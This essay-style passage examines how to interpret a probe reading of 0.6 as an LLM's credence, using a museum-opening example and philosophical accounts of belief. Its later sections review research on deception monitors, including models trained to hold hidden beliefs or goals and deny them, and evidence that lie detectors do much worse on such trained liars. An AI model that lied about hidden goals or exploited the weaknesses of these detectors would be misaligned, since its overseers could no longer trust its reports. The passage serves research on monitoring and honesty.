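A model's stated probability can also differ from the credence behind its choices. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) gives a test for this. Suppose a model states a probability of 0.6 that each of many museums is closed. If 80% of the museums it advises against visiting are closed, but only 40% of the others are, its advice uses information that the stated probability doesn't reflect, so 0.6 can't be the belief behind a rational agent's choices. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Freedman and Toni that models' reported credences break basic rules of probability. But in Smolin and Wilder's best models,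 the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses combined.

A model can have different credences in different runs. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences in the preceding reasoning. The readout for the museum answer therefore has to come from the run that produced that answer.

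### Five readings of the museum answer

The conclusions we can draw from the 0.6 about what the model believes depend on whether the computation is random, whether the activation encodes a distribution, and how sure the researcher is of the readout.

| Reading | What 0.6 means | What one may say about belief | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed feature | The activation has a middling amount of whatever marks false statements | "The model distinguishes this answer from ones it treats as plainly true" | Changing the feature doesn't affect how the model treats the statement |
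| Encoded posterior | The answer is false with probability 0.6 | "The model has a credence of about 0.6 that the museum is closed on Mondays" | The negated statement doesn't get about 0.4, evidence moves the number by the wrong amount, or later layers ignore it |
| Sampled latent | A variational dictionary switches on its "false" feature in 60% of draws | "The activation may represent the answer as false", but nothing about how strongly | Dictionaries with other noise settings or seeds give very different shares |
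| Dropout spread | The readout classifies the answer as false in 60% of passes with random units off | "The model's representation of this answer as true or false is fragile" | The classification survives paraphrases and other small disturbances |
| Analyst's uncertainty | The researcher thinks it 60% likely that the model represents the answer as false | "We don't yet know whether the model believes its answer" | The number stays at 0.6 with more labels and better probes |

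Only the encoded posterior supports a claim about the model's credence. A fixed feature can support a claim that the model believes a statement if it meets the four criteria, because those criteria don't require probabilities. But a middling feature value, such as 0.6, wouldn't settle whether the model believes the statement.

The posterior reading makes the most precise predictions. If the visitor had first mentioned a Monday tour, which is three times as likely if the museum is open, the readout should have been 0.33 instead of 0.6. Editing the activation should also have graded effects. At 0.6 the model might suggest phoning ahead, and at 0.95 it should suggest another day.

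### Turning degrees into yes or no

A report on a model's beliefs often needs a yes-or-no answer. The simplest rule, which philosophers call the Lockean thesis, counts any credence above a threshold as a belief. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and a model has a credence of 0.9 in each of three independent claims: the museum is open on Mondays, entry is free, and the café serves lunch. By this rule, the model believes each claim but doesn't believe that all three are true, because its credence in that is 0.9³, or about 0.73.

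A list of the three beliefs doesn't show the 27% chance that at least one is wrong, or how the claims are related. The credence in their conjunction would be 0.9 if they were all true or all false together, and 0.7 if no two could be false at once, but the list would be the same. Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem. At a threshold of 0.99, three independent claims with credences of 0.995 each pass, but their conjunction, at 0.985, does not.

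The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb avoids the conflict by requiring beliefs to be stable. The agent's credence in a belief must stay above the threshold when the agent supposes anything it doesn't disbelieve. In the example, the model doesn't disbelieve that at least one claim is wrong, because its credence that all three are true is only 0.729, below the threshold of 0.8. If it supposes that at least one is wrong, its credence that the museum is open falls to 0.171 / 0.271, or 0.63. By Leitgeb's rule, the model therefore doesn't believe that the museum is open. The same applies to the other two claims, so the rule restores consistency by removing three beliefs with credences of 0.9.

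Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) developed a graded version of this idea in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. Their probes classify statements as true, false or neither. For each statement P that a model treats as true, they apply a probe to sentences of the form "Given x, P", where x is any other statement that the model doesn't treat as false. The stability of P is the share of these sentences for which the probe's output stays above the threshold. Across 12 models, a statement's probability typically explained less than half of the variation in its stability. They also compared statements with similar probabilities when a simulated user challenged the model. On average, the model's confidence moved more for the less stable statements in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, but the effect was clearly different from zero in only 11 of those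 30.

The measure departs from Leitgeb's rule in how it treats cases where x is false. In the logic that Dies and colleagues use, "Given x, P" is then neither true nor false, and they count those cases against P. If x and P are independent and each has probability 0.9, their estimate would be 0.81, whereas the conditional probability is 0.9. Low stability can therefore reflect doubt about x. When they used another estimator that leaves out these cases, the scores clustered near 1. The measure also considers only one x at a time, so it wouldn't detect the problem with the three museum claims, which appears only if one supposes that at least one of them is wrong.

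Dies and colleagues also checked whether the probes' outputs were coherent. At most 0.21% of pairs of statements satisfied the coherence conditions exactly, but satisfying them typically required adjusting each probability by only 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points, depending on the subject. Some of this approximate coherence may come from training the probes on consistent labels. Dies and colleagues describe the outputs as estimates of a model's support for a statement, not as direct observations of its credences.

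### The strongest case for each reading

The deterministic reading assumes less than the stochastic one. A researcher has to show only that the activation gives a repeatable number and that changing the number changes the output, without specifying a prior, a likelihood or a list of alternatives. The alternatives are obvious for some concepts, but nobody could list them for "this answer is misleading". Interventions are also easier to judge, because the output only has to move in the right direction. Testing a posterior also requires knowing how far the output should move, which is rarely known for ordinary text.

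The posterior reading explains how beliefs change. Suppose a clue is three times as likely if the museum is closed as if it is open. The clue should raise a credence of 0.5 that it is closed to 0.75, but a credence of 0.95 only to 0.98. A feature that accumulates evidence and passes through a logistic function could behave the same way, but a researcher would have to fit the size of each change to data afterwards. The posterior reading predicts the size from how likely the clue is under each possibility. It also fits the finding that moderate steering acts roughly like a change of prior.

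The posterior reading also handles ambiguity better. A feature value of 0.6 could mean that the model can't tell whether the museum is open on Mondays, or that it represents the statement as partly true because the museum opens on some Mondays. A posterior over three possibilities (always open, sometimes open and never open) would distinguish these cases. It would split the probability between "always" and "never" in the first case and concentrate it on "sometimes" in the second.

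### One system at two levels

We may not have to choose between the two readings, because the feature describes how the network stores a quantity and the posterior describes what the quantity means. This is right if a direction encodes the log odds that the museum is closed and later layers use it as log odds. In the same way, a pilot can describe an altimeter reading as a needle position or as a height.

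The reply fails when the two descriptions make different predictions. For a museum that opens on some Mondays, the readouts for "true" and "false" could both be 0.9, and describing them as the probabilities of two exclusive possibilities would then be wrong at any level.

There may also be no feature to describe. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can use this pattern to predict the program's moves, but the program need not represent discovered attacks, because each move may come from a general search. Similarly, a single credence might predict a language model's choices without being stored in any activation.

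Smith and colleagues would still call that a belief, since they attribute beliefs to a system to the extent that doing so predicts its behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many theories of belief don't require an internal representation, but their criteria are for representations, and here there would be none to assess. A probe might still output 0.6, but it wouldn't be reading a stored credence.

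### What changes for a deception monitor

A false answer is a lie only if the model believes otherwise, so a lie detector depends on claims about belief. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) avoid the question of intent by looking for knowing falsehoods, which are statements that the model believes to be false, even if they happen to be true. They accept three kinds of evidence for a belief. The conversation may contain clear evidence for it, such as a web search result. The model may express the belief once the researcher removes a pressure to say the opposite. Or the model may have succeeded in training that required it to learn the fact.

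A credence of 0.6 that the museum is closed counts as a belief if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.8, so whether the answer is a knowing falsehood depends on the threshold. The model may also have had no motive to mislead. If its token probabilities match its credences, it will say "open" in about four runs out of ten because of the random draw. Its fault is that it stated as fact something in which it had a credence of only 0.4. A monitor that keeps the credence can flag this as overconfidence, whereas a yes-or-no lie detector must either ignore it or classify it as a lie.

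Reliable examples of lies for training and testing a detector are also hard to find. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept to this identity under most questioning. They think the instructions changed its belief, so its claim to be Qwen was better described as honest. The effect disappeared when the instructions told it to pretend to be Qwen. A researcher who labelled the original claims as lies would train the detector on honest answers mislabelled as lies.

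Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to have hidden beliefs or behaviours and to deny them. One type learned that the user was a woman and denied knowing the user's gender, but used feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French. Detectors based on activations or token probabilities had a median balanced accuracy (0.5 is chance) of 0.81–0.85 when the original models lied on instruction, and 0.50–0.65 on the trained models. A detector that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues had used the same reasoning to confirm the hidden beliefs, which they note is partly circular. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is a form of lie detection, so researchers can test detectors only on lies they can already identify in some way.

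Cooney and colleagues conclude that lie detectors could be one useful tool among several, but that they are far from supporting claims such as "there is a 95% probability that this model doesn't believe it has this goal".

Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues reported much better results in the same hidden-goal setting. They trained larger probes, which read several layers and many tokens, on up to about 153,000 transcripts. In one test, two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal, but only one of them was lying. A probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. The June results were therefore weaker at least partly because of the probes and their training data. But the probe might be responding to a model's familiarity with the goal it was trained to pursue. Researchers could check this by testing the probe on models that are equally familiar with the goal but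 don't have it.

If one answer in 1,000 is a lie, even a probe with these error rates gives about 32 false alarms for every lie it catches. Someone monitoring the model can still use it to decide which answers to check first, and a fixed feature is enough for that. Claiming that the model believed its answer was false requires more evidence, such as how the model acts in the same run when a decision depends on the answer.

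For a long answer, the monitor should also combine the credences of the claims before applying a threshold, taking account of any claims that depend on each other. Suppose an answer contains 20 independent claims, each with a credence of 0.9. A monitor that applies the 0.8 threshold to each claim separately will pass them all, although there is an 88% chance that at least one is false.
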